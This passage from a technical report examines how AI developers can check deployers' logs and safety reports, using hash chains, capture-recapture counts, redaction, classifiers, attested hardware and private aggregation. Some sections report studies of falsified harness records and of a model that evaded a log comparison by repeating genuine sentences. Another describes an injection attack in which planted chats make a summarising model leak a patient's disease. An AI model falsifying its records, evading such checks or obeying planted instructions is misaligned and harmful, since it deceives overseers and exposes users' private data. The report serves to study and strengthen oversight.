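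| The fine-tuned weights | Honest and invented answers both differ from the base model's | Borrow the weights, or check only the hashes |
| A way to repeat tool results | The model's reaction is checkable, the result itself isn't | Ask whoever runs the tool for its own records |

An audit can mislead if the auditor doesn't know the exact prompt the model received. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues sent 2,000 prompts to each of five companies that hosted Llama 3.1 8B, with randomness turned off so that they needed no seeds. Two companies' results were consistent with what they advertised. The other three diverged more, but two of those were using an older prompt format with an older system prompt, which probably explained much of the gap. A developer that treated the score as evidence of tampering would have wrongly accused those two companies.

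Tool results are also hard to verify because the developer can't always reproduce them. If the pharmacy assistant looked up a customer's prescription on 14 September, the database will have changed by December, so repeating the lookup may not return the same result. The developer can instead feed in the logged result and check that the model would produce the logged reply. But this check would also pass if the company had changed the result and then generated a new reply to match.

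Recomputation is best suited to a deployer that runs the developer's weights unchanged on its own servers, where the developer has no request records but does have the same model. Karvonen and colleagues' test works with vLLM, a popular free program for running models. vLLM already accepts a seed for each request, so the deployer would mainly have to log the seed and the exact input. The test hasn't been tried with speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a model by having a smaller one draft its text.

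The pharmacy company can start depositing hashes tonight, and the developer could then confirm in December that nobody had changed the September log since the deposits. But the developer can't check whether the company's model wrote those 40,000 replies until the company lends the fine-tuned weights, and the hash of those weights would have to match the one in the log.

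## Finding what senders leave out

Suppose the pharmacy company never logged the forged letter of 14 September. Every remaining entry is genuine, the hash chain verifies, and the hashes the company deposited each night match the log. Hashes expose an altered entry because it no longer matches its earlier version, but an unlogged conversation has no earlier version. The developer can discover the conversation only if some other record mentions it.

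### Why a perfect log can't show that nothing happened

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* turns this into a proof. Its model has two kinds of record-keeper. The audited party, here the pharmacy company, writes and signs its own log. It may omit events but never invents them. An independent writer, such as a mail gateway run by somebody else, accurately logs whatever passes through it, in records the audited party can't change.

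The developer cannot tell from the log whether the claim that the assistant drafted no letters in a doctor's name in September is true. The log may be complete, with 40,000 harmless conversations, or the assistant may also have drafted the forged letter and the company left it out. The developer receives the same entries, signatures and deposited hashes in both cases, so it has to reach the same verdict in both. "Undecidable" is the only verdict that is never wrong, because "true" and "false" would each be wrong in one of the cases.

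Signatures and hashes can show that the log hasn't been altered, but even stronger cryptography can't show that it is complete, because the company computes them only from the entries it submits.

Refuting the claim is much easier, because one authentic entry containing such a letter is enough, however many other entries are missing. The developer needs slightly more evidence if the violation is a missing step. In the paper's example, a firm requires a person to approve every external e-mail with an attachment that its AI agent sends. The mail gateway recorded a delivery on 6 March, but the server that issues approvals had no record of one for that e-mail. This refutes the firm's claim only if the server's records for that period are complete, since otherwise the record of the approval may have been lost.

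The assumption that the company never invents entries is generous, but dropping it wouldn't make the claim easier to support, because even more histories would fit the same log. Dropping it would weaken refutations that rest on the company's log alone, though few companies would invent evidence against themselves. The assumption about the independent writer matters more in practice, because the writer's records can support the claim only if no relevant event can bypass the writer. The paper uses records constructed for teaching and doesn't test its method on real ones.

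### The experiment with 28 false records

The paper cites an experiment from *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) on harnesses, the software that passes messages between a model and its tools and usually records what the agent did. The researchers added a hash chain to the records kept by aider, a coding assistant, then altered aider to write false records as it ran. In 14 runs, it left out the model's first reply. In another 14, it added a closing paragraph that the model never wrote, stating that every test had passed. The hash chain verified on all 28 runs because it covered whatever the harness had written.

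Meanwhile, a program outside the harness kept a ledger of every message to and from the model, every process that started and every file that changed. The researchers compared the harness's record with this ledger to find omissions (text only in the ledger) and inventions (text only in the record). The comparison found all 14 missing replies and all 14 invented paragraphs, and flagged none of 28 unaltered aider records.

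Careful reading was a poor substitute. The researchers asked two AI models whether the records were faithful. One model rejected 7 of the 14 records that were missing a reply, but also 5 of 13 honest records. The other rejected 8 of the 14 records that were missing a reply and 11 of 14 honest records.

These 28 runs were an easy test because they used one simple harness and the researchers knew what was false. In a harder test, they fixed the comparison rules before running three harnesses with another company's model. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and did not flag any clean record as containing an invention. On an earlier set, it found 109 of 115 alterations but also flagged 37 of 115 clean records. That number fell to one only after the researchers had read the records and added more exemptions. A model with access to the rules got 35 inventions past the comparison by repeating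 genuine sentences, until a one-line fix blocked this method.

Some omissions happened without tampering. SWE-agent, another coding harness, left out of its log 37 of the 412 tool calls the model made in 28 runs. It rejected most of these calls because of their format, and recorded neither the calls nor the rejections. A company can therefore send an incomplete log without knowing that anything is missing.

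The ledger also depends on the honesty of whoever runs it, which in a real deployment may be the deployer that the developer wants to check. To get around this, Dai and colleagues compared the ledger with the model provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls in the harder test, and the two matched byte for byte. A developer already has such copies if it runs its own API and keeps the requests, but the pharmacy company's developer does not have them.

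### Other records to compare with the log

Neither paper tested sequence numbers, billing records or planted test events as checks on a deployer. The argument for using them relies on the same principle, that the developer needs a record the sender doesn't control.

Sequence numbers are the cheapest way to detect missing conversations. If the company's software numbers a conversation only when it writes the log entry, a conversation that it never logs leaves no gap. The numbers are more useful if the web server assigns them when a customer connects, because a crash that loses 300 entries then leaves 300 numbers missing. An employee could delete a conversation and renumber the others to hide the gap, but the developer would detect this if the company had already sent it that night's highest number.

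A developer can check a deployer's log against its own billing totals. Suppose a bank's chatbot runs on the developer's API, and the developer billed the bank for 212,000 requests in a month, but the bank's log holds 205,000. Retries, staff tests or requests around midnight on the last day could explain the 7,000 missing requests. The developer can also compare token counts. Each new request in a conversation usually carries all the earlier messages, so long conversations use many more tokens. If the missing 3% of requests account for 9% of the tokens, they probably came from unusually long conversations, and the developer has a good reason to look them up one by one.

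To find one missing conversation, the developer has to match individual request identifiers, because the omission is too small to notice in the totals. A conversation of eleven requests is only 0.005% of 212,000 requests, far less than ordinary discrepancies. In one set of unaltered runs, Dai and colleagues could not match 62 of 2,144 model calls, about 3%, mostly because the calls had little or no content.

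The pharmacy company's server bills are less useful. The company rents servers by the hour, so a month with 40,000 conversations costs about the same as one with 60,000. The bills might still reveal a whole server that is missing from the logs. If the company charges pharmacies per conversation, its invoices to them are a better check, because the company loses money if it undercounts. The developer would need permission to see those invoices.

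A host or gateway can keep the other record instead. The hosting firm could count the requests that reach the company's servers, though encryption usually hides their contents. Someone also has to make sure that no traffic bypasses the gateway. Dai and colleagues did this by blocking each run's network access except through their recording program. But a company that has downloaded the weights can copy them to another machine, where the gateway records nothing.

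Even a reliable gateway may not show who acted. In one version of the constructed e-mail case, the agent's signed log lists three e-mails with attachments and the gateway lists four. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* treats this version as undecidable because a person may have sent the fourth e-mail from the same account.

Planted test events are the only one of these remedies that doesn't depend on where the model runs. The company agrees to let a third party attempt misuse 20 times during the quarter, through the ordinary chat window, without telling the company's staff when. Suppose 14 of the 20 attempts appear in the log. The log then seems to capture 70% of such attempts, though with only 20 tests the true share could be between 46% and 88%. If the log also contains 35 real attempts of the same kind, the true number is probably around 50, and plausibly between 40 and 77.

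Planting attempts works only if they look real to the company's staff and software. Someone at the company must still be able to identify them, so that no pharmacy dispenses a drug or calls the police because of one, but that person could warn colleagues. A company that logs everything except one embarrassing incident will usually pass the test.

*Recovering Hidden Wildlife–Vehicle Collisions from Existing Crash Data* (2026) applies a related technique to road accidents. It relabels a quarter, half or three quarters of the confirmed collisions with animals as ordinary crashes, then compares its estimate of under-reporting with the amount it introduced. A developer could test its estimates the same way on its own records before relying on them.

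| Other record | Deployer uses the developer's API | Sender runs downloaded weights privately |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence numbers | Available, since the developer's server can assign them | Useful against losses, and against deletions after the company has deposited a count |
| Billing records | Requests and tokens | Mostly server hours, unless the company shows its invoices to customers |
| Host or gateway | The developer is the gateway | Only if the host and the company agree, and only for that deployment |
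| Planted test events | Available with consent | Available with consent, if outsiders can reach the assistant |

### Estimating the missing misuse reports

The developer may also want to know how many incidents neither it nor the deployer noticed. Ecologists use a method called capture-recapture for a similar problem. They catch and tag some animals, release them, and later catch a second group. The smaller the share of tagged animals in the second group, the larger the estimated population. *Capture-Recapture Estimators in Epidemiology* explains how epidemiologists apply the method to lists of patients instead of catches.

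Suppose the developer's own records flag 60 incidents of misuse of the bank's chatbot, the bank reports 40, and 24 incidents are in both. The developer flagged 24 of the bank's 40, or 60%. If it flags 60% of all incidents, its own 60 are 60% of the total, which is

60 × 40 ÷ 24 = 100

The two sources together list 76 of an estimated 100 incidents (36 only in the developer's records, 16 only in the bank's and 24 in both), which leaves 24 in neither. *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* directly estimates the number of deaths missing from both official and church records. With the incident counts above, its formula gives 36 × 16 ÷ 24 = 24.

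Even if the method's assumptions hold, chance alone makes any total between about 80 and 120 plausible. Matching errors can also distort the estimate, which would rise to 120 if the developer failed to recognise four of the 24 shared incidents as matches.

The calculation assumes that the two sources notice incidents independently, and that each source is as likely to notice one incident as another. The second assumption is probably false for misuse. The developer's filter and the bank will both catch a user who types "write me a phishing e-mail", but both may miss one who spreads a request over eleven polite messages. The table shows what could happen if there were really 200 incidents, 60 blatant and 140 subtle.

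| | Blatant | Subtle | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Flagged by the developer | 46 | 14 | 60 |
| Reported by the bank | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| In both | 23 | 1 | 24 |
| Estimate | 46 × 30 ÷ 23 = 60 | 14 × 10 ÷ 1 = 140 | 60 × 40 ÷ 24 = 100 |

The totals in the last column are the same as before, but the estimate is now half the true number, and 124 incidents went unnoticed by both sources. Because both sources notice mostly blatant incidents, they overlap more than independent sources would, and the developer overestimates the share of incidents it catches. Estimating blatant and subtle incidents separately gives the right answer here, but this remedy is fragile because the estimate for subtle incidents depends on a single shared case. With two shared cases, it would be 70 instead of 140.

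The sources can also influence each other. If the developer tells the bank about every incident it flags and the bank then reports those incidents back, the overlap is too large and the estimate too low. If the bank reports only what it thinks the developer has missed, the overlap is too small and the estimate too high. *Bayesian estimation of a cancer population by capture-recapture with individual capture heterogeneity* shows how much this can matter. The researchers estimated 766, 814 or 958 breast cancer cases, depending on which two of their three sources they compared, and about 803 after combining the two sources that depended on each other.

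Two lists alone can't reveal such dependence, so *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources. Complaints from the bank's customers could be the third. Public incident databases are less suitable because they rely on media coverage and over-represent large English-speaking companies, according to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026). *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of published failures of AI agents, warns that its counts depend on who publishes. These databases probably contain mostly blatant cases, so they might add to the bias.

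The pharmacy company's developer can't do this calculation unless it finds a substitute for its own records, such as complaints from pharmacies. A developer that can do it should treat the result as a rough minimum if it suspects that both sources contain the same easy-to-notice cases.

### How much goes unreported in drug safety

Nobody seems to have measured what share of AI misuse is reported by deployers. In drug safety, researchers have estimated underreporting by comparing voluntary reports from doctors and others with the adverse reactions found through intensive monitoring. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 such studies from 12 countries. The median share of reactions that went unreported was 94%, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. In 19 studies of specific serious reactions to specific drugs, the median was still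 85%.

Later work suggests that underreporting has persisted but varies widely. In *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*, García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023) still call it a major limitation of voluntary reporting. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study in which only 4% of 674 episodes of a life-threatening skin reaction were reported to the national programme. An Australian hospital, by contrast, had reported 71.6% of its severe skin reactions.

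The records used to check for missing reports may also be incomplete. Barrow, Waller and Wise (2006), in *Comparison of hospital episodes with ‘drug‐induced’ disorders*, divided the number of British reports by the number of matching hospital admissions for 20 types of drug reaction. The results ranged from 0 to 130%. A figure above 100% means there were more reports than recorded admissions, so the hospital records probably missed or misclassified some cases.

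These rates are a reason to expect many missing misuse reports, but they can't be used to calculate how many. The pharmacy company files three reports a quarter, which would imply about 17 incidents if 82% went unreported, 50 if 94% did, and 150 if 98% did. Deployers' rates may also differ from doctors', because deployers may have a contractual duty to report and, unlike most doctors, may be reporting on their own product.

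### Reporting only the best run

An evaluation result can include all 500 prompts and answers and still be incomplete, because the company may have left out other runs. Suppose its assistant refuses each harmful request with a probability of 94%. The standard deviation of the refusal rate over 500 requests is

√(0.94 × 0.06 ÷ 500) = 0.0106, or about 1.1 percentage points.

A single run scores 94% on average. The best of five scores about 95.2%, the best of 20 about 95.9%, and the best of 50 about 96.3%. Every answer in the best run is genuine, so rescoring it finds nothing wrong. The gain from reporting only the best run is smaller if the assistant nearly always gives the same answer to the same prompt. It can be larger if the company trains several versions and reports only the one that scores best.

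The best-known evidence of this practice comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies could test many private versions there and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions shortly before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard. The scores also measure people's preferences rather than safety.

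They submitted two identical copies of one model to see how much selection could help. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

Arena, the organisation behind the leaderboard, replied that the margins of error of the identical copies overlap. That's correct, but picking the luckier of two equal models still inflates the score. Arena's stronger objection concerns the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one part of their paper and about 50 points from 20 versions in another, and the result depends on how much they assumed the versions differ. Arena's own analysis found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that gain shrinks as new votes arrive. Both sides therefore accept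 that selection raises scores, at least temporarily.

Singh and colleagues want Arena to publish every submitted score permanently and limit the number of private versions a company can test. Under its policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena still lets a company test several private versions and shares the results only with that company. However, it marks a score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after the model's release, and a company can't stop a public model's test once it has begun.

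### Registering tests beforehand

The pharmacy company's test receives no new votes, so any luck in the run it chooses to report stays in the score. One remedy is for the company to register the test before running it. It would send the developer the setup details it would otherwise report afterwards, the number of runs, and which figure it will report. If it registers five runs and sends results from only four, the developer can see that one is missing.

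Dai and colleagues registered 59 predictions for their later experiments and reported that 45 held as written, so readers can see how many did not. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous capabilities, asks developers to state what results would have changed their conclusion. Developers get full credit only if they also say whether they registered these criteria in advance, publicly or with a credible third party.

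Registration prevents some kinds of selection better than others. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) describes how its researchers locked their scoring rules before collecting any data, so that any later change would be visible in the files' version history. This stops a tester from relaxing the rules unnoticed after a bad result, but it wouldn't stop the pharmacy company from running the test privately 20 times and then registering a version it knows will do well.

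*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) registered its protocol on 25 March 2026 and applied it to six models released afterwards. A pharmacy company could similarly register its tests before it trains the next version of its assistant. It could still train five versions and mention only one, so the registration would have to cover every version it tests.

Once the company has named the version it will deploy, the developer can also rerun the test with unseen prompts of the same difficulty, as it would to check for training on the test. If the original score was partly luck, the new one will on average fall back towards the true rate, as Arena's scores do with new votes. The developer should run the new prompts itself, because otherwise the company could run them 20 times too.

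## Checking data that senders cannot disclose

Most of the checks so far assume that the pharmacy company can show the developer its conversations, but a real company in its position often couldn't. Its logs contain names, prescriptions and illnesses, and data protection law restricts what anyone may do with health data. Pharmacists have a duty of professional secrecy, which their contracts with the company probably extend to its staff. A large pharmacy chain might require the company to delete every chat as soon as it ends, which would leave nothing to send.

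The company may also have commercial reasons to withhold its logs. If the developer sells its own assistant to pharmacies, sharing the logs would show a competitor what the company's customers ask for. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, list user privacy and commercial sensitivity among the obstacles to monitoring AI after release. They add that companies building on a model often expect privacy even from the firm that hosts it.

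The company can redact a name or renegotiate a contract, but it can't recover a deleted chat. So where an agreement requires immediate deletion, any check has to run first.

The table shows four ways for the developer to learn something from conversations it can't read.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What the developer still has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redacted log | The full log, at the company | The log with gaps, and a hash for each gap | The company's account of what the gaps hide |
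| Local classification | The log and the developer's classifier | Counts, and a few records with the customers' consent | That the company ran the classifier on everything and reported the result unchanged |
| Attested analysis or automated summaries | The log, in encrypted form if an enclave processes it | Counts, or short descriptions of groups of conversations | The chip manufacturer or whoever runs the tool, and that the log is genuine |
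| Private aggregation | One number per company, split between servers | The total for all companies | That each number is true and that the servers add correctly |

### Redacting a log without breaking its hash chain

In an ordinary hash chain, deleting a customer's name changes the entry's hash, so the check fails as if someone had tampered with the log. The company can avoid this by hashing the text of each entry first and building the chain from those hashes. In the toy chain of three entries, the number 385 stood for the forged letter. If the company deletes the letter but keeps the 385, the developer can still calculate 649 and 889 and confirm that the chain is intact.

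*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) uses this method in a gateway that decides whether an AI agent may use a tool. When the retention period ends, the gateway clears the encrypted messages, marks the row as redacted and records the redaction as a new entry in the chain. An auditor can still verify the gateway's decision but can't read the messages behind it.

Kodathala calls this crypto-erasure, a term that usually means destroying the key to encrypted data. The difference matters for backups, because clearing a row leaves any backup readable to whoever holds the key, while destroying the key makes every copy unreadable. The company would need a separate key for each conversation, because destroying a single master key would erase the whole log. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that gives its keys an expiry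 date and then erases them from memory, but outsiders can't verify that the system enforces the time limit.

A plain hash can also reveal a short text. A century has only about 36,500 dates, so anyone who has the hash of a customer's date of birth can hash them all in under a second and see which one matches. To prevent this, the company should add a long random number, called a salt, to each field before hashing it, and delete the salt together with the text. If it hashes the name, message and reply separately, it can show the developer the message and reply without the name.

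An employee could still redact the forged letter and label the gap "personal data". While the company still has the original text, an auditor bound by secrecy could check for this by reading a random sample of the redacted passages. Redaction also interferes with reruns. If the original prompt contained "Mrs Nowak" and the developer reruns it with "[name]", a test such as Token-DiFR may find differences even if the log is honest.

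### Running the developer's classifier at the company

The developer can instead send the company a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into categories such as "forged prescription" or "harmless". The company runs it on all 40,000 September conversations and returns only the counts, which might include 38 attempts to obtain restricted drugs. If the classifier runs at the end of each chat, this works even when the company must then delete the text.

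The classifier may work poorly on pharmacy chats. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found gaps in its own safety classifiers using Clio, a tool that summarises how people use a model. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) report in *Clio* that the classifiers flagged only 31% of conversations in a group about unconstrained role-play with sensitive themes. The classifiers also wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs, possibly because CVs, like pharmacy chats, contain many personal details. These comparisons used another model's ratings as the correct answers, so they are only a rough guide. The developer can correct counts for known error rates, but it needs checked examples to measure those rates.

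The company could ask customers for permission to share their chats for this purpose. If 5% agree, the developer gets about 2,000 conversations. These would include only about two of the 38 flagged conversations even if customers who attempt misuse agreed as often as others, and someone forging a prescription is unlikely to agree. The developer can therefore learn from these chats how often the classifier flags harmless conversations, but very little about what it misses. To measure what it misses, the developer can supply invented misuse conversations.

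Counts can reveal private information too, especially for a single small pharmacy. Leaving out the smallest counts doesn't always help. In an example from Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), 70% of 100 conversations show low frustration and 29% show medium, so the remaining conversation must show high frustration. Combined totals for all the company's pharmacies are safer to report.

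The counts alone don't show that the company ran the classifier on every conversation. The company could send a label for each log entry, alongside the entry's hash, and let an auditor check the labels at the company's office by rerunning the classifier on the whole log. This takes computing time but little reading. Rechecking only a small random sample would be less reliable because, as with altered log entries, it would probably miss the 38 flagged conversations if the company had relabelled them as harmless.

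### Analysis inside attested hardware

An enclave can replace the auditor. The company uploads its encrypted log, and the enclave runs the classifier and releases only the counts and an attestation of which program ran. The program could also recalculate the root of the log's Merkle tree and release it with the counts. If that root matches the one the company deposited on 1 October, the counts cover every entry in the deposited log.

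In Google's system, phones encrypt their data and attach a policy that names the programs allowed to process it. A key service, which also runs in an enclave, gives the decryption keys only to those programs. A language model then sorts each transcript into a category, and another program counts the transcripts in each category and releases the totals with random noise added. Google has used this to learn which topics people record with its Recorder app. The system can process around 100,000 inputs per batch using a small model on ordinary processors, according to slides published by USENIX (2026), an association for computing research, so the pharmacy company's month of conversations would fit in one batch.

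The noise provides differential privacy, which limits how much the published result can depend on any one record. In its simplest form, removing one record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. A smaller ε gives more privacy but requires more noise. With ε = 1, the factor is about 2.7, and a single count needs noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4. The developer might see 37 or 40 instead of 38, which would rarely affect a decision.

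Cheu and colleagues assume that the chip manufacturer doesn't collude with the company running the analysis. Their system doesn't yet protect against leaks through side channels, such as the length of the encrypted files or the time a program takes to run. It also doesn't prevent anyone from uploading invented data. If the pharmacy company had fabricated its log before depositing the root, the enclave would count the fabricated conversations like real ones.

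### Automated summaries of usage

A classifier can count only the categories that somebody thought of in advance. Clio, which Anthropic now calls Anthropic Insights, finds the categories itself:

1. A model answers a question about each conversation, such as what task the user wanted done, and leaves out private details.
2. Software groups similar answers and drops groups with too few conversations or accounts.
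3. Another model writes a title and a short summary for each group.
4. A final check by a model removes summaries that still contain private information.

A run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, so the pharmacy company's 40,000 would cost about $20.

Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic tested the accuracy of the company's own tool, Clio, by generating 19,476 chats with known topics in several languages. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Anthropic also ran a privacy audit of Clio on 5,000 real conversations and found no private data in its summaries of grouped conversations.

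The accuracy test covered what people talked about, not whether the model behaved badly. Anthropic warns that summaries about behaviour tend to exaggerate problems, and may, for example, describe ordinary legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice". It strongly advises against using the size of a group to estimate how common a harm is.

In 2026, three outside research groups each used the tool to study about 250,000 conversations without reading any of them. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that badly worded questions produced misleading categories, and that such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations. The researchers first tested their questions on public chats, but some questions that worked there failed on Claude's data. A developer that receives only summaries from the pharmacy company would have the same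 difficulty catching errors.

Rare misuse is a bigger problem because Clio's privacy protections can hide it. Clio helped Anthropic find a network of automated accounts producing search-engine spam, even though no single conversation broke the rules. For safety work like this, Anthropic switches off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and lets a few authorised staff trace results to accounts. The pharmacy company would have to leave both protections on, so a single forged letter would disappear from the summaries. Tamkin and colleagues' published results and the three outside studies of 2026 also leave out business customers, so they don't show how well Clio works on a deployer's logs.

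### Can the summaries leak?

Independent researchers have found a way to extract private information from such summaries. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked their own copy of Clio, using invented medical chats as targets. To learn a person's disease, an attacker who knows their age, gender and one symptom plants 49 chats containing those details and a hidden instruction. If Clio groups these with the person's chat, the instruction makes the model include the disease in the summary.

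In tests with Claude models and about 1,000 other chats, the strongest version of the attack named the right disease for 39% of targets, compared with 22% for guessing without the summaries. A more cautious version named a disease for only 17% of targets but was right every time. When the attacker knew five symptoms, the cautious version succeeded for 8% of targets among 10,000 chats and 2% among 100,000. These experiments omitted Clio's final privacy check, but in separate tests such checks missed major leaks.

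Anthropic had a team at Imperial College London test its release, and the team spent two weeks trying to identify users and failed. Anthropic considers an attack using planted chats possible but impractical, because an attacker doesn't know which weeks a study will cover, and the chats would have to be randomly selected from a huge volume of traffic and then pass a staff review. Annamalai and colleagues don't think these obstacles rule out their attack.

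Anthropic's argument is much weaker for a small deployer. The pharmacy company would summarise all 40,000 conversations from one month, and outsiders might guess which month. Anyone can also open its chat window 49 times, and its chats are about illnesses, like the ones in the experiment.

*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) adds differential privacy to this kind of summary, which gives stronger protection. It groups the conversations with a noisy method and writes each summary from common keywords instead of from the conversations. Google has since used Urania to study how people generate images. According to that study, *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026), evaluators preferred Urania's summaries to ones made without formal privacy protection, and the summaries leaked little information in a test attack compared with the alternatives. Google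 researchers developed Urania, and one of them, Kairouz, also worked on the attack on Clio.

Differential privacy ensures that no single conversation has much effect on the summary. This protects the patient's privacy, but it also means the summary can't reliably reveal a single forged letter.

### Adding up numbers that nobody reveals

Sometimes the developer needs only a total across many companies, such as how many of its deployers had a serious incident this quarter. Each deployer answers 1 for yes or 0 for no, but none wants to admit an incident to the developer. *Prio* (2017) describes a system in which companies split their answers between servers run by different organisations. The developer could run server A, and an industry association could run server B.

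A company splits its number into two parts that add up to it, sending a random number to server A and the remainder to server B. In this toy version, sums restart from zero at 10,007, as hours on a clock do at twelve.

| Company | Its number | Sent to server A | Sent to server B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy company | 1 | 4,310 | 5,698 |
| Bank | 0 | 7,125 | 2,882 |
| Travel agency | 1 | 964 | 9,044 |
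| Total | 2 | 2,392 | 7,617 |

The pharmacy company's two numbers add up to 10,008, which counts as 1. Each server sees only numbers that look random. The servers publish their totals, which add up to 10,009. This counts as 2, so two of the three companies had an incident.

The travel agency could cheat by sending 36 instead of 9,044 to server B. Its two numbers would then add up to 1,000, and the published total would be 1,001. Server B can't detect this, because 36 looks just as random as 9,044.

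### How a proof blocks the 1,000

Prio prevents this by requiring each company to send a proof that its number is allowed. The proof uses the fact that x(x − 1) is zero only if x is 0 or 1. For x = 1,000 it is 999,000, or 8,307 after wrapping around. The servers have to check this without learning x. A simplified version of the proof works like this:

1. The company picks two random numbers, say 5 and 3. It takes one straight line that starts at 5 and reaches x after one step, and another that starts at 3 and reaches x − 1 after one step.
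2. It multiplies the two lines to get a quadratic curve. At step 1, the curve's value is x(x − 1).
3. It splits the 5, the 3 and the curve's three coefficients between the servers, just as it split x.
4. The servers then choose a random step that the company couldn't predict, say step 7. Each calculates its share of the two lines and the curve at that step, and they add their shares together.
5. They accept x only if the product of the lines equals the curve at step 7, and the curve is zero at step 1.

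For an honest company with x = 1, the curve is 15 − 27t + 12t², where t is the number of steps. A company with x = 1,000 can't send its true curve, because that curve isn't zero at step 1. Suppose it sends the honest company's curve instead.

| At step 7 | x = 1 | x = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| First line | −23 | 6,970 |
| Second line | −18 | 6,975 |
| Product of the lines, after wrapping around | 414 | 1,744 |
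| The curve the company sent | 414 | 414 |

The servers reject the 1,000 because 1,744 isn't 414. A false curve can match the true product at no more than two steps, so with about 10,000 steps to choose from, cheating succeeds at most about once in 5,000 attempts. Real systems use much larger numbers, which makes the chance negligible. The servers still don't learn x, because the company's random starting numbers disguise the values of the lines at step 7.

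The proofs require little computation. With five servers around the world, *Prio* ran 5.7 times slower than a system with no privacy protection, while a comparison system using zero-knowledge proofs ran 267 times slower. For a survey of 434 yes-or-no questions, the sender needed 26 milliseconds of computing time.

Engineers are now turning this into internet standards. *Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions*, by Barnes, Cook and colleagues (2026), specifies a general version called Prio3 for the research arm of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. The version dated 14 August 2026 was still a draft. *In-Band Task Provisioning for DAP*, by Wang and Patton (2026) of Apple and Cloudflare, proposes an extension to DAP, the protocol that carries such data between senders and servers.

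### Well formed is not the same as true

The proof shows that a company sent 0 or 1, but not whether that answer is true. A company that had an incident can falsely send 0 with a valid proof. If a company were asked how many of its 40,000 conversations were harmful, it could send 3 when the answer is 300, and the proof would show only that the number it sent is between 0 and 40,000.

With private aggregation, the developer also can't check one company's answer against its own records or ask the company about it, because it never sees individual answers. The method also requires some trust in the servers. Individual answers stay secret as long as one server is honest, but the total is right only if both are. If server B added 500 to its total before publishing it, every company's proof would still pass.

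The proof does limit how much one false answer can distort the result. With yes-or-no answers from 50 companies, one false answer can change the reported share that had an incident by only two percentage points. A similar limit would help with the eleventh deployer from the start of this report, which sent 90,000 conversations after removing every harmful one. If each deployer could contribute at most 1,000 conversations, the pooled rate of harmful conversations would fall from 0.5% to 0.45% instead of to 0.05%.

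### Why noise from each sender makes cheating easier

An exact total can still reveal each company's answer, as it does when all 50 answer yes. The servers can prevent this by adding a little noise to the total. In some systems, each sender instead adds noise to its own answer before sending it, which is called local differential privacy. The sender then doesn't have to trust any server, but a few dishonest senders can distort the result much more than when the servers add the noise.

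Suppose 100,000 people use an assistant that runs on their phones, and each phone reports whether the assistant gave a dangerous answer. To protect the user's privacy, the phone sends the true report 55% of the time and the opposite 45% of the time. About 45% of the reports would be "yes" if nobody had received a dangerous answer, and about 55% if everybody had. To estimate the true share, the developer therefore has to rescale this range of 10 percentage points to 0–100%, which multiplies each report's effect on the estimate by ten.

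Cheu, Smith and Ullman (2019), in *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy*, give the general formula. They count a yes as +1 and a no as −1, and a sender tells the truth with probability (1 + ε) ÷ 2. (This ε is about half the one defined earlier.) If an attacker changes m of n messages from no to yes, the estimated average rises by

2m ÷ (εn)

In the example, ε is 0.1. If an attacker changes 1,000 of the 100,000 messages, the average rises by 0.2, which raises the estimated share of yes answers by 10 percentage points. Without the noise, the same changes would raise the estimated share by one point. The noise that honest senders add causes a typical error of about 1.6 points, so it wouldn't hide the 10-point rise.

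The problem gets worse with more categories. With d categories, an attacker can distort the estimated distribution roughly √d ÷ ε times as much as by just lying about the answers. For 100 types of misuse and ε = 0.1, that is about 100 times as much, so an attacker controlling around 1% of the senders could make the estimate useless. These figures are only accurate to an order of magnitude, but Cheu, Smith and Ullman prove that every local method has a weakness of this kind if each sender sends one message and there are no further exchanges.

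They recommend either using attested software to make senders add the noise correctly, or combining the answers cryptographically and adding noise afterwards. Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* describes a service that uses both cryptographic aggregation and attested hardware to reduce reliance on any one party.

For a developer with 50 deployers, local noise is impractical even if everyone is honest, because at ε = 0.1 the typical error in the estimated share would be about 70 percentage points. If the two servers add noise to the total instead, the typical error can be as low as one or two companies, and a false answer still changes the total by only one.

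## Deciding how much to check

A developer that receives safety information from hundreds of deployers and fine-tuners cannot run all of these checks on everything they send. It has to decide whom to check first and when to stop.

### The loss avoided per hour

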